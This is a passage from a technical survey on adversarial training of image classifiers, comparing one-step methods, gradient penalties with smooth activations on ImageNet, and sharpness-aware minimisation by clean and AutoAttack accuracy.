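All three prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 the gradient-norm penalty became unreliable, probably because a small gradient at the original image does not stop the gradient from changing direction farther from that image. GradAlign was 3.5 points more robust than CURE but about four points less accurate on clean images, so part of its lead may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

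GradAlign still needs a suitable λ. At 16/255, values between 0.25 and 4 gave near-best robustness, but some runs collapsed at smaller values. At 8/255, training for up to 200 epochs caused no collapse.

### Accuracy and training time

Lin compared GradAlign with other one-step methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy under the same type of PGD attack, averaged over three runs without early stopping. "Larger noise" is a stronger version of the random start, and AAER is Lin's own method.

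| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| Random start and AAER | 46.1% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 10.6% | 11.2 |
| Larger noise | 47.9% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 11.0 |
| Larger noise and AAER | 48.3% | 36.5% | 28.2% | 13.0% | 11.2 |
| GradAlign | 47.8% | 34.9% | 27.9% | 11.5% | 36.1 |
| PGD-2 | 45.3% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 16.4 |
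| PGD-10 (PGD-20 at 32/255) | 50.7% | 38.6% | 29.3% | 16.1% | 59.1 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested their own models with AutoAttack. At 8/255, the model trained with a random start kept 42.8% accuracy and the one trained with GradAlign kept 44.5%. At 16/255, GradAlign kept 20.6%, while the random start had already fallen to 0% under PGD. GradAlign's accuracy was about three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD at 8/255, and about eight points lower at 16/255. The PGD figures at large budgets in Lin's comparison are therefore probably too high as well.

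GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain one-step training because its weight update needs double backpropagation. It is also slower than PGD-2, which may be the better choice at 8/255. In Lin's tests, PGD-2 was less robust than GradAlign but had higher clean accuracy (85.1% against 82.1%). When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tuned PGD-2's starting point and step size, it beat GradAlign on both clean (82.2% against 81.0%) and robust accuracy (48.4% against 47.6%). But at 16/255, their PGD-2 runs averaged 9.9% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that most of them collapsed.

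### Stronger noise and other remedies

*Make Some Noise*, by de Jorge Aranda, Bibi and colleagues (2022), introduced the larger-noise method, N-FGSM. *SORA* describes it as using more noise in the random start and no clipping. In the version Lin used, the noise changes each value by up to twice the budget, and a full FGSM step follows. N-FGSM needs no flatness penalty or extra passes, but in Lin's tests it was at least as robust as GradAlign up to 12/255 and less than a point behind at 16/255. At 32/255 its results varied widely between runs, which Lin counts as catastrophic overfitting.

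N-FGSM works with larger noise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that randomness helps only by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the combined perturbation is about one and a half times as long in ℓ2 norm as that of plain FGSM. Shorter perturbations may explain why the original random start helps, but something else must keep N-FGSM from failing.

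Lin's method, AAER, penalises abnormal adversarial examples. The penalty grows with their share of the batch, with how much the attack lowers their loss, and with how much further their scores move than those of normal examples. The last part resembles an input-space flatness penalty, but AAER compares only the network's outputs, which avoids double backpropagation. AAER adds 0.2 seconds per epoch and prevented the collapse at every budget tested, but it has three strength settings, and Lin used different values for different budgets and datasets.

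Other remedies change how the attack starts or how far it moves:

- Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, ignore the smallest gradient entries when they build the attack. In Lin's tests this gave 47.6% robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 6.4% at 16/255.
- Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, start each attack from perturbations found earlier in training.
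- *SORA* describes a group of methods that adapt the step size during training, one of which sets it for each image from the similarity between the noise and the gradient.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs under the same conditions. The table shows some of their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information during training, and ELLE is the search-free version of local linearity regularisation.

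| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Larger noise | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| Larger noise and AAER | 77.7% | 47.4% | 1,864 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 2,943 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| Earlier perturbations | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

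GradAlign beat larger noise by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, and took almost three times as long to train. LIET and starting from earlier perturbations were both faster and more robust than GradAlign. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and was less robust. Pan and Yao also did not reproduce AAER's small gain over larger noise.

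ELLE's low average probably reflects one failed run, since two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give its standard deviation of 25 points. A flatness penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that training won't collapse. Other collapses may not show up in the benchmark, because it keeps the weights with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3% there, although it ends near 0% without early stopping.

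### Weights that drift without raising the training loss

Recent papers differ on what causes the failure. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a planted trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share.

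Pan evaluated points along the line between the current weights and a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. On lines that ended at collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77%, while the one-step training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. The training loss is therefore almost flat in this direction, so minimising it does little to move the weights back. Weight-space flatness does not help here because the flat loss is measured with an attack that no longer works.

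Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight percentage points below its best value. He applied it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, so it too controls how the network responds to input changes. Half of the method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights, and training took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for the multi-step method.

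The evidence for this remedy is limited. Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and three of the four never triggered a reset. The outcome also depends heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to 50.6% robust accuracy, but a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and left the model with 7.9%. Resets could not save plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

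### A reliable search still has to take place

GradAlign improves robustness mainly by preventing the attack from failing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added it to PGD-2 training. Robust accuracy changed from 48.4% to 47.8% at 8/255, where PGD-2 training did not collapse. At 16/255, where PGD-2 often failed, GradAlign raised average robust accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%.

The pattern is the same on ImageNet. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse and kept 30.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.5% with GradAlign. At 6/255, plain FGSM still worked but the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%, whereas on CIFAR-10 plain FGSM collapsed first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these computationally demanding runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

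Logistic regression shows why alignment alone cannot make a model robust. Its input gradient always points in the same direction, so the GradAlign penalty is zero whatever the weights are. FGSM is then a perfect attack, but ordinary training produced the classifier of 3s and 7s that FGSM fooled 99% of the time. The model becomes robust only if training also minimises the loss on the images the attack produces.

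## A gradient penalty on ImageNet with smooth activations

GradAlign controls only the direction of the input gradient, so training with it still needs attacked images. Penalising the gradient's size can work without them, but between 2017 and 2019 this usually did worse than multi-step adversarial training, especially at larger perturbation budgets. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied such a penalty to a newer type of network and came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet, an improvement they credit to smooth activation functions. Their penalty encourages flatness in input space, whereas a later study of activation functions, discussed below, measures it in weight space.

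### The objective and the training recipe

The training objective for one image is

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

where L is the cross-entropy loss, ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225. The usual ImageNet software divides pixel values by about σ before the network receives them, so a change of 4/255 becomes a change of about 0.070. By the dual-norm rule, (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁ is then the first-order estimate of how far an attacker can raise the loss. The objective gives this estimate 1.5 times the weight of the clean loss, which is the ratio that a budget of 6/255 would produce with equal weights. The extra weight may help because the first-order estimate is often too low, as it was for logistic regression. Training computes the penalty by double backpropagation.

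The network is Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer, which is a type of vision transformer. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNet slide small filters across the picture. To save time, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a network that had already finished ordinary training. This shortened a full run from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one on eight V100 graphics processors.

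For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially with PGD-3 at 4/255, also from pretrained weights. They used a recipe by Liu, Dong and colleagues that had produced the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at the time. The penalised model used the same data augmentation, optimiser and number of epochs, but half the learning rate and slightly larger batches.

### Accuracy under AutoAttack

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
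|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalised model is 4.54 points less robust than the adversarially trained one, and its clean accuracy is 0.58 points higher. The robustness gap shrinks to 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 points at 1/255.

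The gaps at the smaller budgets probably make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarially trained model was trained only on attacks at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues concede that the gaps might widen if adversarial training used a smaller budget. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results support this, since their model trained at 2/255 was more accurate at that budget than the one trained at 8/255. But the penalty strength was also chosen for 4/255, so retuning it might help the penalised model at small budgets too.

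Increasing the penalty narrows the gap a little. With weights of 0.6 on the clean loss and 1.4 on the penalty, robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%, a point below adversarial training. A straight line between the results of the two penalised models gives about 51.9% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of adversarial training, which leaves a gap of about 4.2 points. Of the penalty weights tested, 1.4 gave the highest robust accuracy, so a stronger penalty alone does not seem enough to close the gap.

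For larger budgets, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps. The gap between the two models' accuracy widened with the budget but stayed below ten percentage points up to 32/255. Below 12/255, both models were about a hundred times as accurate as guessing, which is right 0.1% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The small gap is less impressive at the largest budgets, where both models' accuracy approaches zero and so can't differ much.

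The penalty looks weaker on CIFAR-10. On a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, the penalised model had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for PGD-3 training. That adversarial baseline is poor, since multi-step training on a similar network did much better on both measures in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Even one-step training with a random start was more robust there than the penalised model, at almost the same clean accuracy. The benchmark used a different recipe, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the narrow gap on ImageNet does not hold for small images and larger perturbations.

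### Checks for masked gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found gradient masking in an ordinary ResNet-50. A ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the images. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack then reduced the model's accuracy to zero, so adversarial examples existed for those images too, and the near-zero gradients had kept PGD from finding them.

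The penalised Swin-B held up much better under additional tests:

- Doubling the number of iterations in all of AutoAttack's components except Square Attack fooled the model on only another 0.02% of images.
- Adding two further attacks, one with a different loss, fooled it on another 0.08%.
- Attacks transferred from the adversarially trained model left 63.59% accuracy, compared with about 54% under a direct PGD attack. Masked gradients would tend to reverse that order.

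The two-point difference between PGD and AutoAttack is also unremarkable. The accuracy of a publicly available Swin-B that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially fell from 59.25% under ten-step PGD to 56.16% under AutoAttack.

### Training time

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed the three kinds of training on the same eight processors:

| Training | Network passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Relative time |
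|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 25.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 62.8% |
| Adversarial training, PGD-3 | 8 | 2.943 | 100% |

Forward and backward passes count separately here, and the measured times closely match the counts. Both methods ran for 100 epochs, so the 37% saving per batch should apply to the whole run.

This comparison gives adversarial training more compute than the penalty. One-step adversarial training needs four passes and PGD-2 needs six, so either would be a closer match in compute. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried one-step training with a random start. The model's robustness collapsed after epoch 43, and by epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.8 points below the penalised model's.

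A stabilised one-step method might therefore match the penalty in less time. N-FGSM, which uses larger noise and prevented collapse at moderate budgets on CIFAR-10, also needs only four passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested neither N-FGSM nor PGD-2. They showed that the penalty takes less time than PGD-3, but not whether it is the best use of five passes.

### The slope beyond the original image

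At the unaltered images, the loss is about equally flat for both robust models. The input gradient has an average ℓ2 length of 0.31 in each, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The curvature, measured as the largest second derivative in any direction, averages 0.79 for the penalised model, 0.75 for the adversarially trained one and roughly a million for the ordinary model.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images towards a copy attacked with five-step PGD, and measured both models' loss along the way. The adversarially trained model had a higher loss than the gradient-penalised model very close to the original image, but a lower loss farther out. Gradient size and curvature rose faster in the penalised model. This is good evidence that the remaining gap between the models arises because the penalty measures the slope only at the original image.

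Measuring the gradient at nearby random points does little to fix this. Training for ten more epochs with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 4/255) added to the images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%, and the extra training may account for part of that gain.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also penalised the gradient at images attacked with PGD-3. They trained the adversarially trained model this way for one more epoch. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point. Nearly all of that robustness came from the earlier adversarial training, so the test does not show how well a penalty at attacked images would work if used from the start of training.

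The models also differ on images that they misclassify even without an attack. The adversarially trained model usually has large gradients on these images, while the penalised model has small gradients on many of them. A small gradient on such an image cannot improve robust accuracy, because the image already counts as an error, so part of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

### Why ReLU obstructs the penalty

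An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's input. The slope of ReLU jumps from zero to one where the input turns positive. Swin-B uses GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. GELU looks like a rounded ReLU, and its slope changes gradually.

Reducing the penalty requires computing how the input gradient changes when the weights change. The problem with ReLU can be seen in a single unit that doubles its input x, adds an offset b, and then applies the activation. If x = 0.5 and b = −0.9, the activation receives 0.1.

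- With ReLU, the input gradient is 2, and its derivative with respect to b is zero. Training therefore has no reason to change b. Yet lowering b by 0.2 would turn the unit off and reduce the gradient to zero.
- With GELU, the input gradient is 1.16, and its derivative with respect to b is 1.58. This predicts that lowering b by 0.2 will reduce the gradient to 0.84, which is what happens.

A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights or making more confident predictions, but the penalty provides no information about which units to switch on or off. Adversarial training avoids most of this difficulty because it uses only first derivatives of the loss.

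Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect on a pretrained ResNet-50, which normally uses ReLU. They replaced every ReLU with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function, which multiplies its input by a logistic curve. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs, and the ReLU version too for consistency. They then trained a copy of each network for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty and another with PGD-3.

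| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With either GELU or SiLU, the penalised network's robust accuracy was less than three points below that of the adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was at least a point higher. The two activations gave similar results, which suggests that smoothness matters more than the exact shape of the function.

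The experiment tested only one penalty strength, with weights of 0.5 on both the loss and the penalty. A ReLU network might train properly with a weaker penalty, though it would probably be less robust. The result applies to penalties that differentiate the gradient exactly, whereas CURE compares gradients at two separate points, which may be why CURE worked with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10.

Besides smooth activations, the gradient penalty needs a suitable optimiser and learning rate. An ordinary Swin-B has an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892, against 37 for an adversarially trained one, so the penalty starts out very large and changes sharply in the first few epochs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that they needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its derivatives, and a small initial learning rate of 0.00001. They also increased the penalty's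 weight gradually over five epochs. Without an adaptive optimiser, or with too high a learning rate, even smooth networks failed at the penalty strengths needed to compete with adversarial training. The researchers suggest that these training choices may have contributed to the weak results of earlier studies.

### How sharply an activation should bend

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) studied whether making a smooth activation bend more gently further improves adversarial training. They used activations whose sharpness depends on a number α, including x/(1 + exp(−αx)), which is SiLU when α is 1. Its largest second derivative is α/2, so a larger α gives a sharper bend and a closer match to ReLU.

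They varied α from 1 to 50 in three versions of the function and trained image classifiers with three forms of adversarial training. They tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The table gives some results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
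|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU with α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

As in the ResNet-50 experiment, adversarial training worked about equally well with ReLU and GELU. But smoothness alone does not guarantee an advantage. Ordinary SiLU was more than three points less robust than ReLU here, whereas it was the most robust of the three activations on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The size of an activation's largest second derivative cannot fully explain the results either, since ELU's is larger than GELU's or SiLU's but ELU did much worse than both. Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

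The study gives little direct support to the explanation of why ReLU obstructs a gradient penalty, because it did not test one. Its proposed mechanism concerns flatness in weight space. Yu, Su and Zhu found that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to individual weights were smallest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They measured these on networks with ordinary training, so the link to robust accuracy is a correlation between two sets of models.

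The best activation for a gradient penalty may well be different. SiLU with α = 14 bends over a range fourteen times narrower than ordinary SiLU does. Outside that range its second derivative is close to zero, so most units would again give the penalty little information about how to change the gradient. This would favour a gentler bend, but testing this idea would require training penalised networks across the same range of α.

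Smooth activations can also use up some of the time the penalty saves. In Yu, Su and Zhu's timings of ordinary training on a ResNet-18, GELU took about 35% longer than ReLU, while SiLU took about as long as ReLU. Both needed about a third more memory than ReLU. Swin-B already uses GELU, so the table above includes this overhead.

### Aligning gradients with edges

The input gradient of a robust model often looks like a faint copy of the picture, concentrated along the edges of objects, while that of an ordinary model looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was about −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust models.

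To find out whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a model to produce it without penalising the gradient's size. They computed a map of edge strength by summing the squares of the image's horizontal and vertical rates of change. The training objective rewarded a high cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of one class's score. They chose the class at random in each step, favouring classes to which the network assigned a higher probability.

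After 128 epochs, the model had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its robust accuracy was about 62% of that from adversarial training, though its objective constrains only the gradient's direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues see this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image directly cause robustness, and as a possible step towards networks that are robust by design.

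Two of their other results weaken this conclusion. The edge-trained model's score gradients matched the edges slightly better than those of either robust model (+0.61), but the model was much less robust than both. They also trained a model to align the absolute value of its gradient with the edge map. The gradient's size followed the edges, but the model was not robust because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels.

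The successful version rules out such flipping because an edge map has no negative values, so a gradient can match it closely only if most of the gradient's entries are positive too. The robustness may therefore come more from making the gradient smoother across the picture than from the edges.

### Independent tests and larger models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured several of the same models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table compares their AutoAttack results at 4/255, including Swin-L's, a version of the network with more than twice as many parameters. The clean accuracies come from RobustBench.

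| Model | Training | Clean | RobustBench | Reznik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% | 53.1% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial (Liu and colleagues) | 76.16% | 56.16% | Not tested |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% | 55.5% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial (Liu and colleagues) | 78.92% | 59.56% | 62.3% |

The two tests use different samples of images, and with 1,000 images a difference of one or two points can easily arise by chance. Both confirm that the penalised models are robust and show a clear lead for adversarial training.

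On RobustBench, the gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training grows from 4.6 points for Swin-B to 5.7 points for the larger Swin-L. Different amounts of training may explain part of the increase, since Reznik and colleagues report that the adversarially trained Swin-L had 300 epochs. The penalised Swin-L does keep high clean accuracy. Only one robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard has higher clean accuracy, and it combines two networks.

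Adversarial training also gets similar robustness from smaller networks. A ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network with 50 million parameters, reached 52.42% robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. This is slightly above the penalised Swin-B, which has 88 million parameters, but the ConvNeXt-S had 3.7 points lower clean accuracy. In an undated copy of the leaderboard, a Swin-L trained with MIMIR had the highest robust accuracy, at 59.68%, almost the same as the 59.56% of Liu and colleagues' model.

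These tests evaluate the weights that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues released, so they verify the measurements but not the training method. No other group appears to have published a retraining of the penalised models. It is also unclear how the penalty would perform with much more data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) notes that adversarial training set robustness records on CIFAR-10 with 50 million additional images, and that its computational demands make it hard to scale up. A 37% saving would matter more in runs of that size, provided the accuracy gap did not grow with them.

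## Flat weights without adversarial examples

The gradient penalty that came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet limits how much the loss changes with the input. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for improving clean accuracy, instead makes the loss flat in weight space and trains only on unaltered images. As a side effect, it makes models somewhat more robust to attacks with very small perturbation budgets, but adversarial training with an equally small budget gives far more robustness for about the same computation.

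### One step of SAM

Finding the exact worst weights within an ℓ2 distance ρ of the current ones is impractical, so Foret and colleagues approximate them with a single gradient step. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights w.
2. Move to w + ρg/‖g‖₂, which is the worst point within distance ρ if the loss is linear.
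3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at the new weights.
4. Return to w and update it with this new gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights, (1.5, 0.2), and its loss is w₁² + 10w₂². The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.05, SAM steps a distance of 0.05 along the gradient to (1.53, 0.24), where the gradient is (3.06, 4.8), and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The first entry of the update is 2% larger than in ordinary training and the second is 20% larger, because the loss curves ten times as strongly along the second weight. SAM therefore puts more of each update into directions where the loss curves sharply.

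SAM's step to worse weights is the ℓ2 version of FGSM, applied to the weights instead of the input. By the same dual-norm rule, SAM minimises L + ρ‖∇_w L‖₂ to first order, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the norm of its gradient with respect to the weights. The exact derivative of SAM's objective includes second-derivative terms, because the worst weights depend on the current ones. Foret and colleagues leave these terms out, and including them in an initial experiment made the results worse.

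A SAM update takes two backward passes, while an ordinary update takes one. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAM cut the test error from 18.8% to 16.5%. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and used the better of its two scores.

### How a weight change can imitate an input change

A little algebra shows how far changes to a layer's weights correspond to changes to its input, the link on which Zhang and colleagues base their case for SAM. Take a fully connected layer that receives the picture x and computes Wx. An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the output by Wδ, and a weight change Δ moves it by Δx. The smallest weight change with exactly the same effect as δ is

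Δ = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

where xᵀ is x written as a row. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖Wδ‖₂/‖x‖₂. If the loss stays low under every weight change of that size, it also stays low when the attacker adds δ to this picture.

The argument failed for the one-weight model with w = 10 and x = 0.1 because, by the formula, the weight would have to change by 1 to have the same effect as an input change of 0.01. A change of 1 is twenty times SAM's default ρ of 0.05. With w = 0.1 and x = 10, a weight change of 0.0001 is enough.

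SAM also computes one weight change for a whole batch, while adversarial training finds a separate input change for each picture. A weight change that imitates an attack on one picture may not raise the loss on the others, so the worst change for the batch can be different from the worst change for any one picture. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with separate worst weights for each picture, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are in practice.

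### Accuracy under attack at a small budget

Zhang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in several ways and tested each resulting model with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. In the table, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are ordinary optimisers, and the budgets listed for adversarial training are those used in training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
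| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

The size of SAM's gain depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' headline comparison is with Adam, where SAM with ρ = 0.4 raises robust accuracy more than sevenfold, from 3.4% to 25.4%. SGD is the fairer baseline because SAM normally runs on top of it. Switching from Adam to SGD alone gains 8 points, and SAM adds another 14, slightly more than doubling SGD's robust accuracy.

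The test budget is also tiny. With an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, an attacker can change a single colour value by 32 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by a little over half a step each, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to record. Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about four times as large. Zhang and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests use 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

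SAM's protection fades quickly as the attack budget grows. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) also tested an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 with ten-step PGD in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop version of the same study. On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget from 1/255 to 2/255 cut the accuracy of a SAM model with ρ = 0.4 from 56.1% to 15.6%. The accuracy of a model trained adversarially at 4/255 fell only from 86.4% to 81.3%.

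Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack follow the same order as those on CIFAR-100. At an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, accuracy was 31.7% with SGD, 43.6% to 51.8% with SAM for ρ from 0.1 to 0.4, and 79.5% or 84.8% with adversarial training, depending on the norm used in training. The paper gives two scores for SAM at ρ = 0.3, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower score is probably correct, because the same model's accuracy was 53.5% under ten-step PGD at this budget and should not be higher under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test.

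### Adversarial training with an equally small budget

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM where clean accuracy matters most, because adversarial training lowers it. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.4 is 4.4 points more accurate on clean images than the mildest adversarial training in the table, but its robust accuracy is more than 32 points lower.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage almost disappears when adversarial training also uses a small budget. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results under ten-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

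| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 56.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 16/255 | 94.5% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 32/255 | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The two methods are closest in clean accuracy when adversarial training at 16/255 is compared with the stronger SAM setting. Adversarial training has 0.2 points lower clean accuracy but is 20 points more robust. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 1/255, the same adversarially trained model kept 82.2% accuracy and the SAM model 56.1%, so the gap is not explained by adversarial training using the same ℓ2 norm as the test. AutoAttack would probably widen the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, replacing ℓ2 PGD with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of SAM with ρ = 0.4 by almost seven points and that of the adversarially trained models by 0.2 points or less.

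SAM is also claimed to train faster than adversarial training. Wei and colleagues point out that SAM doubles the computation of ordinary training, whereas ten-step PGD adds ten times the computation of ordinary training. But small perturbation budgets do not need ten steps. Plain FGSM training, which worked up to 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 tests, takes no more computation than SAM. However, Zhang and colleagues say that some newer variants of SAM are faster than one-step adversarial training.

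SAM's benefit also varies with the network. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 12 points for the PreActResNet-18, but by only 2.9 points for a vision transformer and 2.4 points for a WideResNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 2.5% to 10.4%, while ℓ2 adversarial training reached 32.8% but its clean accuracy was 16 points lower.

SAM did best relative to adversarial training in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. On the Stanford background dataset, SAM with ρ = 0.02 scored 64.8% on clean images and 58.7% under an ℓ∞ PGD attack of 1/255, while adversarial training at 1/255 scored 59.9% and 59.0%. But ordinary SGD also scored 57.3% under this attack, so there was little robustness to gain. On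 VOC2012, the attack reduced SGD's score from 66.9% to 37.7%. Under attack, SAM reached at most 40.4% and adversarial training at 1/255 reached 50.2%, but adversarial training scored only 50.8% on clean images, 16.1 points below SGD.

Neither SAM nor adversarial training offers much protection against attacks like Pixle, which rearranges pixels instead of making small changes to their values. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.5 kept 8.1% accuracy, more than the 4.7% of adversarial training at 1/255 but less than the 10.5% of ℓ2 adversarial training at 128/255.

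### The two-feature model

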